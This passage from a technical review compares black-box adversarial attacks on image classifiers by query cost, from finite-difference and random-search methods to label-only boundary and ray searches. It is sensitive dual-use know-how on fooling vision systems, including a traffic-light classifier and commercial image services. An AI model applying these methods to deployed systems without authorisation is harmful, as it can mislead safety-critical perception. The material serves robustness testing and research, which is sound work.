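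Three of the four people who had made the original claim produced better evidence within months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised a single pattern over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs, so that it had to work from many distances. This white-box attack fooled the Faster RCNN detector on new videos, and the same patterns also fooled YOLO. When they printed three versions and stuck them on a real sign, two only occasionally fooled Faster RCNN. The third, with a much more extreme pattern, worked better. So physical adversarial examples for detectors exist, but in these experiments they needed large, obvious changes and suitable circumstances. Others did not adopt the "curiosity" view either. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a survey of a decade of research, still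 describes adversarial examples as a huge risk.

### Traffic lights in a third of a second

The most striking results in the 2018 paper come from a classifier of dashboard-camera images. The company Nexar had published more than 18,000 of these images for a public competition, each labelled "red", "green" or "no traffic light". Wicker and colleagues tested the winning entry on 1,000 images of 112×112 pixels. It was a small network with three convolutional layers and a reported accuracy above 90%. Changing an average of 4.85 of an image's 37,632 dimensions was enough to change its predicted class. The search took 0.303 seconds per image, including reading and writing files.

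The next experiment targeted the most dangerous mistake, wrongly classifying an image as a green light. About 500 of the 1,000 images were not already classified as green, and the search got the network to classify every one of them as green, with a mean L0 distance of 3.23 and in about 0.21 seconds each. In one example, the network classified a red light as green with 95% confidence after one pixel was changed.

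If the 3.23 average is measured in dimensions and each changed pixel adds three, more than nine in ten of these images needed only one changed pixel. The two averages also suggest that the network was easier to push into "green" than out of it. An untargeted search should need no more changes than a targeted one on the same images, so the images that started as green must have averaged about 6.5 or more to bring the overall average up to 4.85.

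The "every one of 500" images included some classified as having no traffic light, so they were not all red lights. Wicker and colleagues also don't mention removing images that the network had already misclassified. Their plot of the network's training shows test accuracy peaking at about 87%, so some of the 500 may have been green lights whose classification the change corrected. Wu and colleagues repeat the same averages in their later paper, but this isn't a second measurement.

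Still, errors of this kind would have to be very large to change the conclusion that the network is unsafe. The result is also consistent with the tree search, which learns quickly when a failure is only one or two changes away. On some traffic-light images, it found a one-pixel failure, the smallest possible, within eight simulations. For two MNIST digits, it settled on two-pixel changes in fewer than 50 rounds, and Wicker and colleagues confirmed that no smaller change would cause a misclassification.

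None of the networks in the 2018 paper had any defence against adversarial examples, so the results can't show how well the search would work on a network trained to resist them. On ordinary networks, the claim that the search finds failures quickly holds up. Even SafeCV, despite its faults, took an average of 12 seconds on an MNIST digit and 26 on a CIFAR10 image.

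## How do attacks that see confidence scores find failures?

Score-based attacks depend on changes that lower the network's confidence without changing the predicted class. The 2018 search makes no use of such changes. An untargeted attack usually looks for changes that lower the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score. Score-based attacks differ mostly in how many queries they need to find such changes.

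### Measuring one slope at a time

A white-box attack reads this information off the gradient, which gives the slope of the margin for every value in the image at once. A black-box tester can measure the same slopes by trial: raise one value by a small amount h and query the network, lower it by h and query again, then divide the difference by 2h. This is the method of finite differences:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

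Here f is the number the attack tries to reduce, and eᵢ is an image with a 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Suppose h is 0.0001 and the margin is 0.20002 after the increase and 0.19998 after the decrease. The slope is 0.2, so lowering the value at position i by 0.1 should cut the margin by about 0.02.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used these slopes to run the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack without access to the network's internals. The attack minimises ‖x′ − x‖² + c·f(x′), which is the squared L2 distance from the original plus a penalty, weighted by c, that stays above zero until the class changes. The penalty compares the logarithms of the scores rather than the scores themselves, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all its confidence to one class. In one test, the network gave the target class "grand piano" a score of 0.0006%. Doubling that score changes the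 difference between the raw scores by only 0.000006, which is easy to lose in rounding, but changes the difference between their logarithms by 0.69.

The difficulty is the number of queries. At two queries per input value, one full gradient takes 6,144 queries for a 32×32 colour image and 301,056 for a 224×224 one. Chen and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet network that takes 299×299 images, for which a full gradient takes 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

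ZOO measures only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries, changes those values and picks again. On photographs, it searches for a coarse 32×32 pattern of changes and stretches it over the whole image, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203. If the coarse pattern isn't enough, the attack moves to a 64×64 pattern and then a 128×128 one. On these finer grids, it samples more often from the regions that have already changed most, since they probably affect the network's output.

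On MNIST and CIFAR10, ZOO found failures nearly as close to the original images as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack did. In the untargeted test, ZOO succeeded on every image, with mean L2 distances of 1.50 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR10, against 1.48 and 0.18 for Carlini-Wagner on the same networks. In the targeted test, it succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR10. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time, but its mean distance was 1.20, against 0.37 for Carlini-Wagner.

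These results took many queries. Chen and colleagues point out that the ImageNet attack measured at most 192,000 slopes per photograph, fewer than the number of values in the image. Measuring that many slopes still takes 384,000 queries. The grand piano test used a photograph of a bagel that had resisted the untargeted attack. It first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. Without the step from coarse to fine patterns, it had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

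The step h, 0.0001, is only about one-fortieth of a brightness level, so a service that accepts only ordinary image files would usually round both test images to the same picture and return the same scores. Gradient masking, where a network's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples remain, can also defeat finite differences. If the scores are flat around the image, the measured slopes are as uninformative as the computed gradients.

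### Random directions and remembered slopes

Changing one value at a time is wasteful, because each pair of queries tells the tester about a single value. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* instead adds faint random noise to the whole image, queries the result, and then queries the image with the same noise subtracted. The difference gives the slope along that noise pattern. Multiplying each pattern by its slope and averaging over n patterns gives an estimate of the gradient:

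g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

P is the score of the target class, each uᵢ is a fresh image of Gaussian noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise (0.001 in the experiments). The technique is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), which others had developed for optimisation without gradients. The attack moves every value of the image by a fixed step in the direction the estimate indicates, clips the result so that no value is more than 0.05 from the original, and repeats.

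Each estimate used 50 queries, one for each of 25 random noise patterns and their opposites. Because the space has 268,203 dimensions, 25 random directions capture very little of the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the two are almost at right angles. The attack still works because the estimates are right on average. Over hundreds of steps, their errors point in different directions and partly cancel, while the small components along the true gradient add up.

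On 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly chosen target class, the attack succeeded against Inception-v3 99.2% of the time within an L∞ distance of 0.05. It used a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to compute one full finite-difference gradient. That many queries would have cost about $22 at the rate the image-recognition company Clarifai then charged for one of its classifiers ($2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500).

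The paper claims that NES needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, but concedes that it made no direct comparison. This matters because the NES attack could make much larger changes. Changing all 268,203 values by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of about 26, more than twenty times ZOO's average on the same network. ZOO also tried to make the change as small as possible, while the NES attack stopped at the first failure within its limit. Some of the saving surely comes from using random directions, but these figures don't show how much.

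A variant works when the network returns only the top class and its score. The ordinary attack can't start there because it needs the target class's score, which is missing from the output. The variant instead starts from a picture of the target class and gradually makes it resemble the original image, checking at each stage that the target class still ranks first. Between stages, it uses NES to raise the target's score so that the picture can move closer to the original without losing the target label. It succeeded 93.6% of the time with a median of 49,624 queries, roughly four times as many as the attack needed with all 1,000 scores. The same approach got Google's Cloud Vision service to label a photograph of skiers as "dog", at an L∞ distance of 0.1. This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate.

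NES estimates the gradient from scratch at each step. *Prior Convictions* (2018) proves that a standard least-squares estimate already makes the best use of the queries, in a certain sense, and that existing attacks amount to this estimate. Saving more queries therefore requires prior knowledge of the gradient. The gradient changes little from one step to the next, and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes. The paper's attack therefore keeps a running estimate and corrects it with a few new queries before each step. Such methods are called "bandit" methods, after a gambler who learns which slot machines pay while playing them. *Prior Convictions* reports a two- to sixfold improvement "in terms of success rate and query efficiency", but this figure combines two measures, so the saving in queries is unclear.

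*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) kept ZOO's framework but shrank the space it searches, using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. This cut ZOO's mean number of queries by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. A 93% cut from 384,000 queries would still leave about 27,000.

### Random search without slopes

A tester can make progress without knowing the slope by trying a change and keeping it if the margin falls. SimBA, which Guo and colleagues published in 2019, uses a simple form of this approach. It picks a direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions (in the simplest set, each direction changes one value of the image) and adds a small step in that direction. It keeps the change if the true class's score falls. Otherwise, it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it moves on to another direction.

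Each direction takes at most two queries. The L2 distance is easy to control because the directions are perpendicular, so T accepted steps of length ε add up to a distance of ε√T. For example, 100 accepted steps of length 0.2 give an L2 distance of 2.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) makes much bigger changes, altering a whole square of the image at each step. The loss it tries to reduce is again the margin, according to *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024).

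In the L∞ version with limit ε, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers the colour values by ε. It then repeatedly picks a random position and, for each colour, sets the square there to ε above or ε below the original. After each change, it uses one query to measure the new margin, and undoes the change unless the margin is lower than the best so far. The search ends when the margin drops below zero or the queries run out.

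The squares get smaller on a schedule fixed in advance. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224×224 image, they are about 50 pixels wide. Halving their area reduces the width to about 35 pixels, and halving the area twice more reduces it to about 18. Large squares are useful early on because they make large changes to the margin. Later, most large squares would undo changes that already help, so smaller ones are more likely to be accepted.

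Two choices explain much of the attack's efficiency. First, it keeps every pixel value at the edge of the allowed range, except where values are clipped at black or white, so no step leaves part of its allowance unused, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes. Second, it changes pixels in squares, which suits convolutional networks because their filters combine neighbouring pixels. Shifting a whole block the same way avoids the partial cancelling that happens inside a filter when each pixel gets independent noise. The L2 version samples its squares differently, because under L2 a change in one place leaves less allowance for changes elsewhere.

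Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best previous L∞ attack in the untargeted test on ImageNet. They also report that it had higher success rates than gradient-based white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. White-box attacks have more information, but following a useless gradient can work worse than using no gradient at all. Square Attack tries large changes and uses only the result, so gradient masking doesn't affect it.

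### Learning from every answer

Random search discards nearly all the information it gets from its queries. When it rejects a square, it doesn't record the result, which contained information about what doesn't work. RIBA, the attack presented in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026), stores every change it has tried together with the resulting margin, and trains two small models on this record. The critic predicts the margin for a change that the attack hasn't tried. The actor holds a mean and a spread for each value of the image, from which it draws the next change.

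The tester can compute the critic's gradient, so the actor can improve against the critic without querying the network. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times. This extra computation on the tester's own machine reduces the number of queries, which is worthwhile when a service charges per query. The critic has a single hidden layer of six units, so the updates need little computation. Each episode lasts one step and the image under attack never changes, so RIBA has more in common with the bandit attacks than with most reinforcement learning.

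Krone and colleagues ran SimBA and Square Attack on the same networks and images, with a limit of 10,000 queries. All the attacks were untargeted. The table gives the attack success rate, followed by the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another instead of scanning it with filters.

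| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR10, L∞ 8/255 | Inception-v3, ImageNet, L∞ 0.05 | ViT-B/16, ImageNet, L∞ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.81%; 233 / 116 | 84.8%; 1,567 / 1,021 | 80.4%; 1,154 / 690 |
| Square Attack | 100%; 147 / 67 | 99.6%; 221 / 31 | 99.9%; 204 / 102 |
| RIBA | 100%; 107 / 50 | 99.2%; 239 / 66 | 100%; 311 / 79 |

Half of the photographs that Square Attack changed successfully on Inception-v3 took 31 queries or fewer, so the stripes and the first few large squares were enough for many of them. NES had a median of 11,550 on the same network and at the same distance, but that was for targeted attacks, which are much harder, so the two medians are hard to compare. Square Attack's mean is seven times its median because a few difficult photographs took most of the queries. SimBA appears weak here, though an L∞ limit may not suit a method whose steps control the L2 distance.

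Medians alone make RIBA's advantage look clearer than it is. On CIFAR10, RIBA needed 27% fewer queries on average than Square Attack, but Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA on that network and dataset while running the other attacks with their recommended settings. On ImageNet, Square Attack had the lower mean on both networks, although RIBA had the lower median on the vision transformer and did better on the hardest 5% of photographs for Inception-v3, with a mean of 2,069 queries against 2,779. The mean matters most to a tester who pays for every query and has a thousand images to check, so Square Attack was still the cheaper choice for photographs in 2026.

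Using the logarithms of the confidence scores matters for score-based attacks in general. RIBA uses them in its reward, an idea borrowed from ZOO, and without them its mean number of queries on CIFAR10 rose from 107 to 579. This increase is far larger than the difference between RIBA and Square Attack.

RIBA can also send queries in batches, because no new change depends on the result of the previous one. With eight images per batch, it needed 24 batches instead of 107 single queries. This raised the total number of images to about 190, so batching helps when time or the number of calls is limited, but not when the service charges per image.

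Defences change the number of queries needed far more than the choice of attack does. Against a CIFAR10 network trained to resist adversarial examples, RIBA succeeded on 18% of 100 images, and its successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average. A strong white-box attack with 10,000 steps also reached 18%.

Bayesian optimisation uses each answer even more heavily. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of any untried image and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The model's slope provides an estimate of the gradient, also with an uncertainty. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) first makes five queries at points chosen to reduce the uncertainty about the local slope. It then takes up to 30 steps, updating the model after each, before refining the slope estimate again.

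GRAPE's contribution is to rank directions by the expected drop if the direction does lead downhill. An earlier method picks the direction most likely to lead downhill. Suppose the model predicts a slope of −2 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and −0.2 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both lead downhill with a probability of 97.7%, so the earlier method ranks them equally. GRAPE ranks the steep direction higher because its expected drop is about 2.05, compared with 0.21 for the shallow one.

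The rule's weakness is that it ignores how likely a direction is to lead downhill. A direction with an expected slope of zero and a standard deviation of 3 scores about 2.4, ahead of both earlier directions, although it is as likely to lead uphill as down. Suwandi and Yin regard this as useful exploration, and the five refining queries are meant to keep such uncertainty small.

GRAPE needed 216 queries on average on MNIST at an L∞ distance of 0.3, and 341 on CIFAR10 at 0.2. The best of eight other methods needed 719 and 1,123, but those methods were random sampling and other kinds of Bayesian optimisation, not attacks designed for images. Square Attack's mean of 147 in the table above was also on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR10, within a limit less than a sixth as large. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups trained their networks separately and chose different images,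 and Suwandi and Yin treat a CIFAR10 image as 1,024 values instead of 3,072. Still, Square Attack used fewer queries under a tighter limit, so there is no sign yet that GRAPE reduces the number of queries needed for score-based testing, although it greatly reduces the number needed for Bayesian optimisation.

### Changing only a few pixels

The attacks described so far mostly spread faint changes over the whole image. The 2018 method instead made large changes to a few pixels, and some score-based attacks take a similar approach.

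The extreme case is the one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai published in 2019. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's two coordinates and its three colour values. The search uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and makes each new one by adding a fraction of the difference between two candidates to a third. With a fraction of one half, adding half the difference between pixels at (20, 8) and (14, 10) to one at (10, 12) gives a new pixel at (13, 11). The colours combine in the same way. The new candidate replaces its parent if it gives the true class a lower score or, in a targeted attack, gives the target class a higher one.

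Most single-pixel changes don't affect the predicted class, so the search needs the scores to rank them. The 2018 search could still find one-pixel failures on the traffic-light network because the network had so many.

Sparse-RS, by Croce and colleagues (2022), uses random search. The tester chooses in advance how many pixels to change. At each step, the attack swaps some of the changed pixels for others, gives them new colours and keeps the result if the loss improves. A variant called Patch-RS moves and recolours one connected patch instead.

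*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin coloured rectangles on the image, typically 24 pixels long and one or two wide, at any position and angle. The attack tries 25 random strokes, one query each, and keeps the one that most reduces the true class's score. It repeats this until the strokes cover a set share of the image, usually 1% or 2%. It then removes one stroke at a time and tries 25 replacements, accepting one only if it improves on the original. With 18×2 strokes, this second phase raised the success rate on a ResNet-50 from 64.0% to 84.6% at 1% coverage, but only from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. Circles and ellipses of about the same area worked nearly as well.

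Gupta and colleagues got these results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, using the same ImageNet images and hardware for each attack, a limit of 10,000 queries and a 2% setting. IMPACT is a 2025 attack that evolves several irregular patches at once. The mean query count includes each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
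| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE uses only slightly fewer queries than IMPACT, and its main advantage is that it takes less time. Its success rates need careful interpretation because its 2% limit applies to the average coverage of the whole batch rather than to each image. The attack stops adding strokes when that average reaches 2%, and the average includes images it has already finished with. Suppose 90% of the images are misclassified after five strokes of 48 pixels, or about 0.5% of their area. The average would reach 2% only when strokes covered almost 16% of each remaining image, unless a separate limit on the number of strokes stopped the attack first. The hardest images may therefore have far more than 2% of their area covered, which a strict patch limit wouldn't allow.

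Targeted attacks remain hard with so few pixels. At the 2% setting and 10,000 queries, STROKE reached its target on ResNet-50 for 43.0% of images, compared with the 57.8% published for IMPACT. STROKE did much better on VGG16, where it reached its target for 80.0% of images.

In the 2018 paper, the attack changed between 113 and 287 pixels in each of the four VGG16 photographs. Two per cent of a 224×224 photograph is about 1,000 pixels, but that setting is not the average number of pixels changed. At the 1% setting, STROKE fooled VGG16 on every image after 231 queries on average. At 25 queries per stroke, that is about ten strokes of 24 pixels, or at most about 240 pixels on a typical image, which is within the 2018 range.

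This is only a rough estimate from the number of queries, and it compares 500 images with four. Wicker and colleagues also searched for the failure with the fewest changed pixels, while STROKE stops at the first failure it finds. The same problem affects the CIFAR10 comparison, where STROKE succeeded on every image at a 5% setting, or about 51 pixels, and the 2018 average was 9 (probably pixels). STROKE's 56 queries per image can't be compared with the 2018 results, which give running times instead. STROKE also receives scores and may use any colour, whereas the 2018 search needs only labels and paints pixels black or white. So the newer attacks find few-pixel failures quickly, but they don't show that the 2018 method's counts were too high or too low.

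STROKE's results also illustrate how much a defence's effectiveness depends on the chosen distance. On two versions of ResNet-50 trained to withstand small L2 or L∞ changes, STROKE succeeded on every image and needed an average of 381 and 243 queries respectively, compared with 796 on the ordinary ResNet-50. Only PatchGuard, which is designed for local changes and limits the influence of any small region on the prediction, held up to some extent. It reduced STROKE's success rate to 55.2% and raised the mean to 4,817 queries.

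## How do attacks that see only the predicted label find failures?

In a label-only attack, helpful and useless changes to an image produce the same label until the predicted class changes. That happens only when the image crosses the decision boundary, the surface that separates the images a network puts in one class from those it puts in others. According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), label-only attacks therefore have to search within a narrow region around that boundary.

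A query provides little information when its answer is easy to predict. If a random change near the original image has a 1% chance of changing the label, querying the changed image provides only 0.08 bits on average, compared with one bit if both outcomes were equally likely.

Most label-only attacks start from an image that the network already puts in a different class from the original, even if the two images look nothing alike. Random noise usually works for an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack can start from a picture of the target class. The attack then moves this image towards the original, staying near the boundary between classes, where small changes can alter the label. It keeps only images that the network still classifies differently from the original, so a tester can stop at any point and have such an image. The image counts as an adversarial example only if it is close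 enough to the original.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) turned this idea into a random walk. Each round of its Boundary Attack adds a little random noise to the current image, then adjusts the result to keep its distance from the original image the same. If the network still misclassifies the result, the attack moves it slightly towards the original and queries the network again. It keeps the new image if the network misclassifies that too, and otherwise returns to the previous image.

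The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, so the attack shortens them. It also shortens the inward steps when too few succeed, and the search has converged once their length approaches zero.

The walk is simple but slow. On the ImageNet network ResNet-50, it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge. That many queries would take about 11 hours at the 1,800 requests per minute that Google's image service allowed in 2019. Far fewer queries were enough to make the change to the image almost invisible.

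Brendel and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack's final images were as close to the originals as those from the best white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared L2 distance was less than half that of Carlini-Wagner. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, object that this comparison used a single penalty weight for Carlini-Wagner instead of searching for the best one for each image. With that search, Carlini-Wagner reached a mean distance of 1.94 on ResNet-50, against 3.77 for the Boundary Attack. But they stopped the Boundary Attack after about 261,000 queries, not 1.2 million, so their test doesn't show how close its images would have come with more queries.

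The evidence on gradient masking is clearer. Brendel and colleagues attacked networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that makes the gradients vanish. A simple gradient attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still found failures. The changes it needed were larger than on the undefended networks, by about 8% for MNIST and 52% for CIFAR10. They also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, using only the top name returned. Most of these attacks needed larger changes than on the ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

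### HopSkipJump, step by step

The Boundary Attack discards every step that lands on the wrong side of the decision boundary. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the predicted labels from both sides to estimate the boundary's orientation.

The attack first runs a binary search along the straight line between the misclassified image and the original. It queries the midpoint. If the network misclassifies the midpoint, the boundary lies in the half nearer the original, and otherwise it lies in the other half. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the line's length, or about 0.02 if the two images are 20 apart.

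The second step estimates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region. Starting from the boundary image x, the attack takes B random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, moves a tiny distance δ along each, and queries the results:

g ≈ (1/B) · Σᵦ φ(x + δuᵦ) · uᵦ

Here φ is +1 if the network misclassifies the image and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose an image had only two values and the four test directions were right, up, left and down. If the network misclassifies the images for right and up but gets the other two right, the estimate is (right + up − left − down)/4, or (0.5, 0.5), which points diagonally up and to the right.

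Binary search stops slightly inside the misclassified region, so more than half the test images may come back as +1. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average answer φ̄ from each one:

g ≈ (1/(B − 1)) · Σᵦ [φ(x + δuᵦ) − φ̄] · uᵦ

If 70 of 100 images are misclassified and score +1 each, and the other 30 score −1, the average is 0.4. Subtracting it gives each misclassified image a weight of 0.6 and each correctly classified one a weight of −1.4, so each image with the rarer result counts for more.

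Next, the attack steps in the estimated direction. In round t, it first tries a step whose length is the current distance to the original image divided by √t. It halves the step until the network misclassifies the result. A new binary search towards the original then starts the next round.

Stepping away from the boundary and then searching back towards the original image can bring an attack closer to the original. Suppose the original is at (0, 0) and the network misclassifies everything above the line y = 1. An attack at the boundary point (2, 1) is 2.24 from the original. It steps straight up by 2.24 to (2, 3.24), and the search back towards (0, 0) meets the boundary at (0.62, 1), which is 1.18 from the original. The next round reduces the distance to 1.06, close to the minimum of 1.

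Chen and colleagues prove that, for a two-class problem with exact gradients and a smooth boundary, these rounds converge to a point where the line to the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. A curved boundary can have several such points, and the attack may converge to one that isn't the nearest. The distance it finds is therefore again only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius.

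### What one round costs

The first round uses 100 test directions. With ten halvings and one query to check the step, it takes at least 111 queries. The published settings require a more precise boundary search, which takes 18 halvings on CIFAR10 and 26 on ImageNet, but the test directions still use most of the queries. Round t uses 100√t test directions, so the fourth round uses 200 and the 25th uses 500. A limit of 1,000 queries allows about five rounds, and a limit of 25,000 allows about 50.

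Near the boundary, a tester can estimate direction from labels almost as well as from exact slopes. On a 32×32 colour image with a flat boundary, 100 labels give an estimate whose cosine with the true direction is about 0.14, compared with about 0.18 for exact slopes along the same 100 directions. Using only labels therefore reduces the cosine by about a fifth, and the tester also needs extra queries to return to the boundary.

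Rounding is a problem here, as it is for ZOO. At a distance of 2 on a CIFAR10 image, δ changes a typical value by only about 0.00001, which would be lost to rounding in an ordinary image file. A tester whose service accepts only such files would have to use larger test steps and get a rougher estimate.

### Searching for the shortest direction

A second family of attacks searches over directions from the original image instead of moving an image along the boundary. For a direction θ, Cheng and colleagues define g(θ) as the distance to the nearest misclassified image in that direction:

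g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the network misclassifies x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖

Although the predicted label jumps from one class to another, the distance from the original image to the decision boundary usually changes smoothly with the search direction. The OPT attack can therefore estimate the slope of this distance by finite differences, as score-based attacks do with confidence scores. OPT also works on classifiers that have no gradients, and Cheng and colleagues used it to find adversarial examples for boosted decision trees.

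Each value of g takes a binary search, and OPT averages over 20 random changes of direction for every slope estimate. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces most of these searches with a single query each. If the boundary is 3.0 away in the current direction, the attack tests the new direction at the same distance. A misclassification there means the boundary is nearer in the new direction, and a correct answer usually means it is further away. *Sign-OPT* reports that this reduces the number of queries five- to tenfold. *ADBA* (2024) tests two directions at the same distance and, if only one causes a misclassification, prefers that one, so it doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly.

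In the HopSkipJump experiments, Chen and colleagues ran three of these attacks against the same ResNet, using 1,000 CIFAR10 images. The table gives the median L2 distance each attack reached after a given number of queries.

| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| OPT | Untargeted | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
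| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Boundary Attack | Targeted | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
| OPT | Targeted | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Raising every value of a CIFAR10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. In the untargeted test, HopSkipJump's distance was a third of that after 1,000 queries, while the other two attacks were still above 1.74. HopSkipJump's lead narrowed with more queries, so it matters most to testers with a limited number of queries.

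The order of the other two attacks is less certain. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack did much better than OPT after 20,000 queries, with a median distance of 2.71 compared with 5.26. Cheng and colleagues found that OPT did better at around 125,000 queries, with a mean distance of 4.71 compared with 5.98. A few difficult images can raise a mean a lot, and the two groups used different samples of 100 images.

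### RayS

OPT and HopSkipJump were designed mainly for L2. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) introduced a search for L∞. Under L∞, an attack can change every value by the full limit, so RayS searches only directions in which every value of the image goes up or down by the same amount. It needs no gradient estimate and no misclassified starting image.

RayS starts with a direction that increases every value in the image. It flips the direction of the whole image, then of each half, each quarter and so on, down to single values if the budget allows. After each flip, it queries the network with one image at the shortest distance that has caused a misclassification so far. If the network classifies that image correctly, RayS drops the flip, so most useless flips take only one query. Otherwise, it runs a binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

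With a limit of 10,000 queries and an L∞ distance of 0.05, RayS succeeded on 98.9% of images for Inception-v3, using 748 queries on average. Square Attack, which sees the scores, averaged 221 queries in Krone and colleagues' tests on the same type of network with the same distance and query limit. The two tests used different images, but the comparison suggests that an untargeted L∞ attack needs roughly three times as many queries when it can't see the scores.

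RayS's lead over HopSkipJump on photographs is harder to judge because the two papers report conflicting results for HopSkipJump. Chen and Gu report that it succeeded on only 19.9% of images for ResNet-50 within 10,000 queries. In HopSkipJump's own evaluation, also on a 50-layer ResNet, it found misclassified versions of half the images within 0.017 of the originals after 5,000 queries. That would be a success rate of at least 50% at Chen and Gu's looser limit of 0.05. The settings must have differed significantly, which is a reason to use common benchmarks such as BlackboxBench. On CIFAR10, where the two papers roughly agree, both attacks succeeded on nearly every image and RayS needed about a fifth fewer queries.

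RayS can also expose defences that only appear to work. Under a white-box attack of 100 gradient steps, a CIFAR10 network trained by a method called adversarial interpolation had a robust accuracy of 75.3%, against 50.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. Under RayS, with up to 40,000 queries per image, the first network's robust accuracy fell to 46.9%, below the second network's 54.0%. A label-only attack is therefore worth running even when the tester has the network's weights.

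### Why a chosen class costs more

A targeted attack has to reach the region of one chosen class, which is often further away than the nearest wrong class. With HopSkipJump on ImageNet, the median L2 distance after 20,000 queries was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones. Chen and colleagues also note that a targeted search may get stuck far from the best solution because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

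For attacks that search over directions, even finding one that leads to the target class is difficult. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) built RayS-style directions from pictures of unrelated classes and tested 200 distances along each. Only 21.5% of the directions reached the target class on CIFAR10, 3.6% on CIFAR100 (100 classes) and 0.5% on ImageNet (1,000 classes).

GuidedRay, published in September 2026, builds its directions from a picture of the target class. It compares the original with this picture value by value and keeps only whether each value has to go up or down. For example, if the original has the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and the target picture has 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the direction is up, down, up, because a tie counts as up. The attack then moves all three values by the same amount, chosen so that the L2 distance moved equals the distance between the two pictures.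 Here the amount is 0.41, and the resulting image is 0.61, 0.29 and 0.91.

That image differs from the target picture, so the network may not put it in the target class. Directions built this way reached the target class on 38.7% of attempts on CIFAR10 and 10.1% on ImageNet, so GuidedRay tries many. It makes variants of the target picture by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and tests each resulting direction with one query. When the network returns the target class, GuidedRay accepts the direction and uses RayS's search to shorten the distance. Some other recent ray searches are guided by a surrogate model, which GuidedRay doesn't need.

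Yuan and colleagues tested 1,000 images per dataset with one target picture each. The table gives the targeted attack success rate after 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Bounce is a 2024 attack that exploits the geometry of the boundary.

| Attack | CIFAR10, L∞ 0.03 | CIFAR100, L∞ 0.03 | ImageNet, L∞ 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay | 31.3% / 81.0% | 5.3% / 30.4% | 24.6% / 40.2% |
| Bounce | 10.8% / 69.5% | 1.8% / 26.1% | 15.6% / 29.0% |
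| HopSkipJump | 8.7% / 51.8% | 1.4% / 16.6% | 18.3% / 35.5% |
| RayS | 14.1% / 38.9% | 0.6% / 3.0% | 0% / 0% |

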